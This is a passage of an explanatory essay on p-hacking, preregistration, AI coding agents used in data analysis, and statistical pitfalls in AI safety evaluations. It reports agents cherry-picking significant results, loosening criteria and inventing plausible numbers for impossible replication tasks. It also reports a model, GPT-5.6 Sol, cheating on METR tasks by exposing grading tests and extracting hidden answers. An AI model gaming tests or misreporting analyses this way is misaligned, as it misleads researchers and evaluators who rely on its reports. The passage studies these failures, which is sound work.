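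Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose which outcome to emphasize, they could have claimed success in 48% to 56% of the later trials, close to the earlier 57%. The range depends on whether the two successful trials are among the twelve. The twelve benefits may not be real, since trials that measure a dozen secondary outcomes will often find a significant result by chance.

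Some of the earlier successes were probably genuine, such as the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which monitored deaths against strict thresholds. But seven of the 30 earlier articles did not specify a primary outcome, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had switched outcomes.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. They found that a switch to tougher comparisons could not explain it, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. Two other differences may also have contributed. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less to add, and NHLBI staff were directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Since every later trial was registered, the results don't depend on which researchers chose to register. However, the comparison can't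 separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000.

### Registered studies in psychology

Psychologists can usually choose whether to register a study, so comparisons in psychology can use registered and unregistered studies from the same period, but researchers who register may differ from those who don't. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier comparisons and adds its own. The table shows the share of results that were positive in three of these comparisons.

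| What researchers committed to | Registered | Not registered | Which results counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered Reports only | 44% | 96% | The first hypothesis tested |
| Registered Reports and other preregistrations | 64% | 79% | The main research question |
| Preregistrations only | 69% | 68% | All registered hypotheses, or all main-text results |

The first row comes from Scheel and colleagues (2021), who compared Registered Reports with 152 standard articles that contained the phrase "test the hypothesis". Researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would lower the 44%. But a difference in hypotheses can't explain the 96%. Even if every hypothesis in the standard articles were true, studies that ran one planned test and were always published would need 96% power to get positive results that often, and few psychology studies come near that. Scheel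 and colleagues counted partial support as positive, which makes 96% somewhat easier to reach. P-hacking and publication bias probably explain most of the remaining gap, and the comparison can't separate them because Registered Reports prevent both.

The last row comes from Van den Akker and colleagues, who excluded Registered Reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on related topics from the same year. They found no difference in positive results and no significant difference in effect sizes, which, expressed as correlations, averaged 0.29 in the preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 people against 116), and more of them included a power calculation done beforehand (55% against 23%).

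This is weaker evidence against preregistration than it looks. For the unregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones nobody had a motive to p-hack. That may be why they found only 68% positive results, when studies of main hypotheses had found 79% or more. For the preregistered studies, they counted only hypotheses with a result in the article, so the 69% excludes any failed hypotheses that researchers left out. Larger samples should also produce more positive results when effects are real, although adjusting for sample size made no difference.

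Van den Akker and colleagues point out that researchers who preregister may also be more junior or more conscientious than those who don't. Conscientious researchers might have p-hacked less anyway, which would make preregistration look more effective than it is. *scientific reform* describes an experiment that would avoid this problem by requiring some researchers, but not others, to publish all their work as Registered Reports. Nobody can run this experiment, so causal claims about these reforms are, in the paper's words, "practically out of reach".

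### Registration with and without a plan

Economists can register a trial with a short description or attach a full analysis plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, tested whether this difference in detail matters. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021.

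Registration alone made no clear difference. Among results close to the 5% threshold, those from preregistered trials were 1.8 percentage points less likely to be significant, with a standard error of 2.7 points. But among preregistered trials, results were 6 to 14 points less likely to be significant if the trial had an attached plan, depending on the model, and this difference was significant in four of the five models. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that journals were 2.1 times as likely to publish a significant result as a non-significant one when there was no plan, and 1.4 times as likely when there was one.

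The study used loose definitions. It counted a trial as preregistered if its entry was dated before the trial ended, by which time the researchers could have seen early data. Requiring registration before the start would have left only 29 articles. It also counted any attached document as a complete plan, whatever it contained. Misclassifying late or thin plans would tend to hide a real benefit. Self-selection could instead exaggerate the benefit, since economists who write a plan may be those least inclined to p-hack.

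### A preregistration that was not there

Readers often treat the word "preregistered" as a sign of quality without opening the registry. A 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* showed why that is risky. *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, reported that new findings replicated at a high rate, 86%, and credited practices such as large samples, transparent methods and preregistration. Its co-authors included Leif Nelson, one of the three psychologists behind the 2011 disclosure rules, and Brian Nosek, who co-founded the Center for Open Science.

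According to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the study's observational design could not show that these practices had caused the high rate. They also checked the registration, and *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* reports that the project originally set out to study whether merely investigating a phenomenon makes its effects shrink. Replicability was not the planned outcome, and the analyses of it were not preregistered, although the published study claimed they were.

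The journal retracted the paper in 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), lists the missing preregistration, incomplete reporting, and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The retraction shows that experts in preregistration can make a false claim about it and that peer review can miss the error, but it doesn't show that the individual findings were false.

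To check a claim that a study was preregistered, a reader can open the registry entry, compare its date with the start of data collection, and compare its hypotheses, outcomes and analyses with those in the article. A registration for one question does not cover tests of another, even on the same data.

### Objections and replies

A common objection to preregistration is that researchers depart from their plans without saying so. In the 2023 review of registered studies, few of those that changed a primary outcome disclosed the change. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study of preregistered survey experiments in which about 40% of the published articles left out an experimental condition and about 70% left out an outcome. Defenders of preregistration reply that nobody could have measured these departures without the plans. That is true, but a plan helps the reader of a particular article only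 if somebody compares it with the article. Registered Reports are better in this respect because an editor has to approve each change.

Many researchers also register late or not at all. *Registration of published randomized trials* (2018) combined studies covering 5,144 medical trials and estimated that the share registered, including those registered after they began, rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. The American Economic Association's journals have required authors to register field experiments since January 2018, but only 35% of the results that Brodeur and colleagues took from those journals came from preregistered trials. A registry's date stamp can show that a new experiment was registered late, but it is less useful when the data already exist, because it can't show whether the researcher had looked at them.

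Others worry that a rigid plan might discourage researchers from following up surprises, and that writing a detailed one takes time that junior researchers can least spare. Simmons and colleagues answer that researchers should explore, as long as they report the work as exploratory or repeat it exactly. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports about as novel and creative as 57 standard articles, and considerably more rigorous. Van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered articles took no longer to review and received slightly more citations. Both comparisons cover only published work, so they leave out ideas that researchers abandoned because planning them was too much trouble.

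Szollosi and colleagues (2020) make a deeper objection, that preregistration cannot repair weak theory. A statistical test is informative about a theory only if the theory clearly implies the hypothesis being tested. If "coffee helps memory" could explain better recall, worse recall or no change, a detailed plan for one t-test doesn't make the theory any clearer. They also see little reason to expect that filling in a registration form will lead researchers to better theories. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* makes the related point that even if every finding in psychology replicated, the findings might not produce any general understanding.

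Defenders can accept this and still want preregistration. *The torture of straw men*, a reply to a different critique of scientific reform, argues that both frequentist and Bayesian statistics support a distinction between predicting a result and dredging the data for it. A test fixed in advance still has a 5% false positive rate, even if its hypothesis is badly motivated.

In the worked example with few true hypotheses, ending p-hacking cuts the share of false findings from 76% to 36%. Reducing it further to 6% would require half of the hypotheses researchers test to be true, and preregistration doesn't make a hypothesis more likely to be true.

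## Letting an AI system do the analysis

Running one more analysis used to take a researcher some effort, which is partly why Schimmack doubted that anyone combines four p-hacking practices in every study. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself, removes most of that effort. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. Within minutes the agent had tested every pair of variables and reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). If the dataset had nine variables, the agent would have tested 36 pairs. When there are no real patterns, the smallest of 36 independent p-values is below 0.019 about half the time.

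This agent said how widely it had searched. If an agent describes only its final analysis, a user who doesn't read its log knows as little about the other analyses it tried as the reader of a journal article knows about the ones the researchers left out. Many researchers are now in this position. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

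### Compelling findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues tested what agents do with data that contain no real effect. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, half randomly assigned to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, each measured after six and twelve months. The programme affected none of them. They told the agent in its prompt that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and asked the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. The agent could choose the outcome, the participants to include and the control variables.

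Across about 100 such datasets, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. Choosing the most significant of 18 outcomes would produce a false positive at most about 60% of the time, so at least three of the four agents must have made other choices that raised the rate. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's finished analyses on new data with no effect, only 4% to 6% came out significant. The tests were sound, and the false positives came from choosing among them. The 4% to 6% corresponds to Rubin's error rate for the published test, and the 98% to the error rate of the whole search.

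The result was the same with real data. The researchers took data from three published experiments and either shuffled the treatment labels or invented a treatment that nobody received. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of the 102 datasets.

Three of the four agents corrected nearly all of their significant results for multiple testing, typically counting more than 300 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as their finding, and at most a quarter of the reports on significant results gave it in their opening lines. The counts were also unreliable. GPT-6.1-Sol analysed shuffled versions of one dataset 200 times and counted anywhere from 12 to 1,252 tests. As with forking paths, the agent counts only the tests it ran and omits those it would have run on different data.

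### Replaying the agent

An AI agent can repeat its search for an analysis as often as necessary, starting from the same prompt with different data and no memory of earlier runs. A human researcher can't do this. Gunsilius and colleagues use such reruns to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result.

Suppose coffee does nothing. In 1,000 datasets, one particular analysis, such as comparing men's recall, will give p ≤ 0.05 in about 50. Suppose an agent reports this analysis for 100 of the 1,000 datasets, including 10 of those 50, so it chooses the analysis 20% of the time when the result is significant and 10% of the time overall. Of the 100 reported results, 10% have p ≤ 0.05 instead of 5%, so a reported p-value of 0.05 should count as 0.10. The selection multiplier is the ratio of 20% to 10%, which is 2, and the corrected p-value is the reported p-value times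 this multiplier.

In practice the researcher has only one dataset, so the procedure uses random parts of it:

1. Run the agent once on all the data, and keep its p-value and its code.
2. Draw many random subsamples, each much smaller than the full dataset.
3. Run the saved code on each subsample, and sort the subsamples by whether their p-value is at or below the original one or above it.
4. Start the agent afresh on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt, and count how often it settles on the same analysis.
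5. Calculate the multiplier from the two rates and adjust the p-value.

The subsamples contain no repeated observations, because an agent might notice duplicates and behave differently. In early runs, agents noticed when the description of the data gave the wrong sample size, and spent time trying to reconcile it with the actual size.

One application uses a famous survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania that economists had used to study a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. When asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify, GPT-6-Luna reported that the rise had added about three employees per restaurant (p = 0.0252). The researchers then replayed the analysis on almost 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants.

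| | p at or below 0.0252 | p above 0.0252 |
|---|---|---|
| Replays | 1,135 | 1,850 |
| Same analysis chosen | 143 (12.6%) | 133 (7.2%) |

If the rise had no effect, only 2.52% of datasets would belong in the first column, so the overall rate is 0.0252 × 12.6% + 0.9748 × 7.2%, or about 7.3%. The multiplier is 12.6/7.3 = 1.72, and the corrected p-value is 0.043. The corrected p-value is uncertain because the number of replays is limited. In this test, a result counts as significant only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for that value is below 0.05, and here it was 0.052.

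In the simulated employment trials, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The typical multiplier was 19, which turns a p-value of 0.04 into 0.76.

### What the correction assumes and costs

The correction covers only the agent's choices. It assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data and gave the agent no feedback. A researcher who reads the first answer, asks for another control variable and then tries a second agent adds her own search, which replaying the agent can't reproduce.

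The multiplier for small subsamples also has to be about the same as for the full dataset, or larger. More replays can't fix a mismatch, since they only measure the wrong multiplier more precisely. The agent must describe its analysis truthfully and judge correctly whether a replay matches that analysis. The people or restaurants in the data have to be independent of one another, which rules out most time series.

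Finally, the original analysis has to recur in the replays. After a request like "find me something interesting", an agent may choose a different analysis every time. Even in the employment trials, 19 of 99 original analyses never recurred in 640 replays. The procedure treats such results as not significant.

The replays take most of the time. Gunsilius and colleagues used between 240 and 3,000 per analysis, and an agent could take up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the code took to run. The correction also reduces statistical power. When the programme actually raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, compared with 49% for the corrected test. A researcher who already knows what she wants to test is therefore better off putting the full analysis in the prompt.

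### When agents refuse and when they comply

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher et al., 2026) tested the two agents in 640 sessions, using data from four published papers and eight prompts. The agents refused when a prompt openly asked them to manipulate the analysis until the result was significant. They complied when asked to look for the largest estimate the data could support, which involved much the same search but was presented as a responsible way to report uncertainty.

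In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same two agents the immigration question that Breznau's human teams had worked on. They gave each agent a neutral prompt in 20 runs, told it in another 20 that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and told it in another 20 to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to that hypothesis. The table shows in how many runs the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

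| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its conclusions. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% under the neutral prompt to 26% under the third prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. Anyone who checked only the estimates would have thought the instruction had little effect.

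Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Claude Code specified what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral prompt, but in only eight under the third prompt. One such rule required at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule supported the hypothesis, whereas at least six of the eight under the third prompt did. In three runs, the agent visibly loosened its criterion.

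A companion study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code and Codex recognised this every time when they had only the files. When they also had the published article and a request to select the results closest to it, Claude Code recognised only 70% of the impossible tasks and Codex 60%. For the rest, they used the article to produce plausible numbers. The request doesn't explain Claude Code's errors, since it recognised only 63% when given the article without the request. The request may have made Codex worse, since it recognised 90% with the article alone, but the difference is three tasks.

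### Why the prompt matters so much

The same kind of agent refuses to p-hack in one experiment and does so almost every time in another. Much of the difference probably comes from what the agent is asked to deliver. Stating a belief in the prompt doesn't require the agent to do anything. An open request to manipulate results is easy to recognise as misconduct. A request for a compelling finding sounds innocent, but an agent that reports no effect has arguably not done what the team asked.

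When asked for the most statistically compelling result in the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with that result, explaining that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence. Its multiplier there was almost exactly 1. But when given the gentler request in the employment trials, it reported a false positive 74% of the time. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the wording may not be the only reason for the gap.

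An agent can also favour significant results that don't support the user's side. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding for a pro-immigration think tank. It tested six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which showed less support for welfare where there were more immigrants. It had described the search in its log as a check for breadth and not "a result-driven decision", but the replays gave a multiplier of 2.42.

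Findings about particular models also go out of date quickly. Miao, Pritchard and Zou reported in 2026 that agents told to adopt pro- or anti-immigration personas tended to find results that matched those personas. Gunsilius and colleagues got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.6: 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects. But with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

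Better models may not solve the problem. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes how well an analyst can find the truth from whether anything besides the evidence shapes the conclusion. In the restaurant replays, GPT-6-Luna seems to have been a capable analyst, since an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of its analyses methodologically sound. But it was at least twice as likely to choose a given measure of employment when that measure gave the most significant result. Reviewing each analysis separately would not have revealed this pattern.

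### Language models as measuring instruments

Researchers also use language models to produce the data. A model can label thousands of texts by topic or emotion in the time a person takes to label a few dozen. AI developers also use models to grade other models' answers in safety tests. Both uses require choosing a model, a prompt and settings, and each combination gives somewhat different labels or grades.

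Suppose the psychologist collects 1,000 diary entries from coffee drinkers and 1,000 from people given decaf, and has a model label the cheerful ones. In each group, 20% of entries are actually cheerful, and the model labels all of those correctly. But it mistakes some energetic writing for cheerfulness, so it mislabels 10% of the coffee drinkers' other entries and 5% of the decaf drinkers'. It will label about 28% of the first group and 24% of the second as cheerful, a gap that gives p = 0.04. The labels are 94% accurate, yet a single test planned in advance has a false positive rate of slightly over 50%. With 10,000 entries per group, the rate would be close to 100%, because a larger sample measures the model's bias more precisely.

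Using another model or rewording the prompt would lead to different labeling mistakes, so the psychologist can also choose among the resulting sets of labels. With four models and five prompts, she has 20 sets before she has decided anything about exclusions or controls.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, and compared the conclusions with those based on human labels. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about a third of the hypotheses, and labels from small models for about half. These error rates include effects that were missed or reversed, as well as false positives. More accurate models led to fewer errors but did not eliminate them, especially when results were close to the significance threshold.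 A researcher who wanted a significant result could nearly always get one by trying a few models and prompt wordings.

The psychologist can label a random sample by hand to check whether the model makes more mistakes in one group than in the other. In the diary example, overall accuracy would look reassuring, and the psychologist would find the problem only by comparing the groups.

### Preregistering for the next model

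Ordinary preregistration offers little protection here. The texts usually exist already, and labelling them takes so little time that a researcher could try 20 prompts in the morning and register the best one in the afternoon. A June 2026 proposal is to preregister for a model that has not been released yet. The researcher registers her prompt, her analysis and a rule for picking the model, such as the first one a named developer releases after a certain date. She waits for that model and runs the analysis once. Nobody outside the developer can have tried the prompt on that model beforehand.

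How much this helps depends on whether the new model makes the same mistakes as its predecessors. If the psychologist picked a prompt because an older model happened to mislabel entries in her favour, a model with different mistakes will probably not repeat the result, but if both models mistake energy for good cheer, the new one will repeat the false finding. Researchers can study this retrospectively, by choosing prompts on older models and applying them to existing later ones, or prospectively, by registering a plan and waiting for a new model to be released. The retrospective test is quicker, but it relies on the researchers not having seen the later model's labels.

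Waiting for a new model also doesn't change the texts. If the coffee drinkers in the sample happened to be more cheerful than the decaf drinkers, any accurate model will find the same gap. A psychologist who noticed the gap with an older model and then registered a test for the next one would still be testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. She would need new diary entries to avoid that.

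## Running a safety evaluation of an AI model

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, or behaves harmfully, for example by helping a user make a weapon. The tester gives the model a set of tasks or requests, grades its responses and compares the score with a threshold. Like the psychologist in the coffee experiment, the tester has many choices to make, and can often rerun the whole test within hours to see how a different choice changes the result.

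### What the tester has to choose

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom, from the choice of model to unreported pilot studies. Vaccaro wrote the list for experiments on how AI agents behave, but most of it applies to safety evaluations too. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into simulated company networks. The table goes through the main choices the developer would face, in order.

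| Choice | An option that can make the model look safer |
|---|---|
| Model version | Test the public version, which refuses many requests |
| Prompts | Use one generic instruction for every model |
| Tools | Provide no internet access or hacking software |
| Attempts | Let the model try each network once |
| Elicitation effort | Spend two days looking for its best performance, not two months |
| Grader | Give no credit for getting halfway in |
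| Exclusions | Count refusals as failures to break in |
| Threshold | Call the model dangerous only if it gets into half the networks |

Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model to show what it can do. It includes better prompts, more tools, more attempts and extra training on similar tasks.

A tester could defend any of these options. Cutting off the internet, for instance, stops the model from looking up the answers. But the choices can change the score a lot. If the model refuses 30 of 50 tasks and succeeds at four of the other 20, it scores 8% when refusals count as failures and 20% when the tester excludes them. The 8% describes what an ordinary user would get, and the 20% is closer to what someone who got around the refusals would get.

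Small losses from poor settings also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, calculate that if each of nine settings lets a model show 90% of what it could otherwise do, it shows only 39% overall (0.9⁹). They treat this as an illustration, since a good setting can partly make up for a bad one. They also audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law, and found that basic settings were often missing. Only 18% of the full-text papers gave the date of the test, and only 21% of those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, reported whether that feature was on.

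Vaccaro showed how far such choices can move a result by testing whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Combining nine models, five questions and several ways of asking gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed a stronger effect than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Part of this spread may reflect real differences between the models. But a researcher could have supported any of the three conclusions by reporting only a few versions.

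### When the tester hopes to find nothing

Scientists usually want a significant result, so the main worry in research is false positives. A developer running a safety evaluation usually hopes to find nothing, because finding a danger could delay a release or require expensive safeguards. The main worry there is false negatives, where the test misses a real danger.

A developer wants a high score on public leaderboards. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that Meta tried 27 private versions of Llama 4 on one leaderboard and published only the best. On a test of hacking ability, a low score is normally more convenient for the same developer. But a developer may want a high score to advertise its model's skill at finding security flaws, and an outside tester who builds a reputation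 by discovering dangers has the scientist's usual incentive to report a positive result.

Selective reporting can produce false negatives as well as false positives. Suppose the developer has ten versions of the hacking test, and each would detect a real danger 80% of the time. If the versions are independent, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one misses the danger, and the developer could publish only that result.

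But a developer can get a false negative without selecting anything. A coffee company that wants to say its coffee doesn't disturb sleep could test two groups of 20 people once, as planned, and publish the result. If the coffee worsens sleep by 0.6 standard deviations, the test has 46% power, so it will probably find no significant effect. A safety evaluation with one prompt, no tools and a single attempt has the same weakness.

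Some remedies for p-hacking are less useful in safety evaluations. Preregistering a weak test doesn't make it stronger. The Bonferroni correction can make dangers easier to miss, because it requires stronger evidence from each test before the developer has to admit a danger. A false positive rate of 5% doesn't protect the public if the test misses most dangers. Powerful tests help, as does a statement of the largest danger that the results can't rule out.

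Even testers who want to find dangers can't be sure of finding them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out nearly all the capabilities a determined attacker could. It was also piloting tiered testing, in which quick automated tests came first and more thorough ones followed if the results were worrying. This saves time, but if the quick tests miss a danger, nobody runs the thorough ones. AISI listed the risk of such false negatives as an open scientific question.

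Elicitation can also exaggerate what a model can do. If the tester keeps adjusting the prompt until the model solves the test tasks, the final prompt may work only on those tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance recommends setting aside 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score and tuning the prompt on the rest. The tasks set aside are a hold-out sample, which again makes the final test smaller. A tester with 200 tasks might have only 50 left for it.

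### What a clean result rules out

If the model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all 50 trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 5.8%. Fifty failures are therefore still compatible with a true success rate as high as 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Trials with no success | Highest true rate not ruled out |
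|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The same table applies to harmful answers. Even the 0.3% rate in the last row may be too high for a popular model, because a million harmful requests would then produce 3,000 harmful answers.

The success rate also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a task in 5% of single attempts will solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The 64% figure is more relevant when an attacker can tell whether an attempt worked and try again, as someone breaking into a network usually can. The 5% figure is more relevant when an attacker can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, which may be true of someone asking for a recipe for a poison.

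Two models that both average 5% over many tasks can also differ in how reliably they solve each task. One might solve each of 100 tasks one time in 20, while another solves the same five every time and never solves the others. Both score about 5% with a single attempt per task, so an evaluation needs repeated attempts to distinguish them. With 20 attempts per task, the first model solves about 64 tasks at least once and the second still solves five.

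### Error bars for an evaluation

If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of 400 requests, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 16% to 24%. This assumes the 400 results are independent. But suppose the tester wrote 40 scenarios and reworded each one ten times. If the model responds the same way to all ten versions of each scenario, there are only 40 independent results. The standard error is then 6.3 points, and the interval runs from 8% to 32%.

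Clustered standard errors account for correlation between results from the same scenario by treating the scenario, rather than the request, as the unit. They also account for correlation between repeated runs of one request. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for analysing evaluations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the standard errors testers usually report. The paper adds that if a model's answers involve some randomness, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

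Repeated runs remove only some of the uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Suppose a model solves the same 20 of 100 hacking tasks every time, so its accuracy on those tasks is exactly 20%. As an estimate of its accuracy on similar tasks, that 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and rerunning the test can't reduce it, because a different 100 tasks might have been easier or harder. If the model instead has a 20% chance of solving each task on any run, running each task ten times cuts the standard error from 4 points to 1.3 for both kinds of accuracy.

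NIST describes two sets of puzzles on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On puzzles about tables of data, the models mostly got a given question consistently right or consistently wrong, while on logic puzzles they were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Safety testers nearly always need to know a model's accuracy across tasks like those in the test, since attackers can try other tasks.

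Comparing two models on the same requests can make a test more powerful without adding requests. Suppose an old model gives 80 harmful answers to 400 requests and a new one gives 96. If the tester treats these as separate samples, the difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of 2.9 points and is not significant. But if the new model fails on the same 80 requests plus 16 more, the standard error of the difference is 1 point, and the new model is clearly worse. A developer who used the first calculation could report no significant change.

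### Twelve ways to instruct a judge

These error bars don't include uncertainty from the grader, which in many evaluations is another language model, called an LLM judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much the wording of the judge's instructions affects the results.

Zhang collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, then had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific information that would help someone carry out the harmful act. Zhang asked the judge to check each claim in an answer separately in six of the sets and to give one overall verdict in the other six. Half of the sets in each group also described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations had three versions that differed only in wording.

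For DeepSeek V3, the share of answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the difference came from the wording of the judge's instructions, not from the two features that Zhang varied deliberately. Three versions asked for claim-by-claim checks by an expert. The version that called the judge an "expert in AI safety assessment" gave a rate of 13.3%, the one that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator" gave 15.3%, and the one that called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" gave 33.3%.

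Suppose a regulator required a rate below 20%, a threshold invented for this example. DeepSeek V3 would pass under three of the 12 wordings, with 13.3%, 15.3% and 17.8%, and narrowly fail under a fourth, with 20.3%. A developer who picked one wording at random would have a 25% chance of passing. With the same model answers, a developer who tried three random wordings and reported the lowest rate would have a 62% chance.

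The other models were less affected on average. GPT-4.1 ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2% and would have passed under every wording. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of the six under all 12 wordings, so a large difference between models persisted when the judge changed. Smaller differences did not persist, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under some wordings and less safe under others.

The type of request made an even bigger difference. The rate for copyright requests, such as asking for the text of a book, changed by 39.6 points, compared with only 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they alone could shift the overall rate by about 10 points, and they account for most of the average swing. The study is therefore better evidence that a single headline figure can shift easily than that judges disagree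 about requests for help with weapons.

Zhang also had no human verdicts for comparison, so it is unknown whether 13% or 37% is more accurate. The study used one benchmark, one main judge and one answer per request, and other judges might be more or less sensitive to wording.

Messing found almost the opposite about wording. He had three judges grade 141 answers from another safety benchmark, using five prompts and three randomness settings. Disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for 44% of the variation, while prompt wording accounted for less than 5%. The two results may be compatible, because 94% of Messing's verdicts were "safe" and the judges were unanimous on most answers, which left few borderline cases for wording to affect. Messing also regards his estimate for wording as a minimum.

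In both studies, a tester who uses one judge and one prompt leaves a source of error out of the error bars. A larger sample doesn't help, as with the mislabelled diary entries. In Messing's safety data, intervals meant to contain the right value 95% of the time did so 80% of the time. Using several judges helps. So does checking a sample of verdicts against human ones, which the International Network recommends.

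### Three scores for one model

In one striking published example, the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on a single scoring decision. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task at which the model fails half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) warned in January that the time horizon is not how long a model can work by itself.

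GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. In one, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's June post on the model (METR, 2026) reports the result under three ways of scoring these attempts.

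| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so it could have published only the 11.3-hour figure and still followed its own method. Readers would then not have known that another rule gave a figure at least 24 times as large. None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at exploiting computer systems, which is also relevant to safety. Leaving out attempts with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

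The two higher figures also lie far outside the range the tasks can measure. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on five of those. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that only five tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on scores OpenAI had supplied from other tests and on the long-term trend. Readers can see from the table how little the main test contributed to that conclusion.

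### Choices in fitting the curve

Scoring is only part of the calculation. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task is

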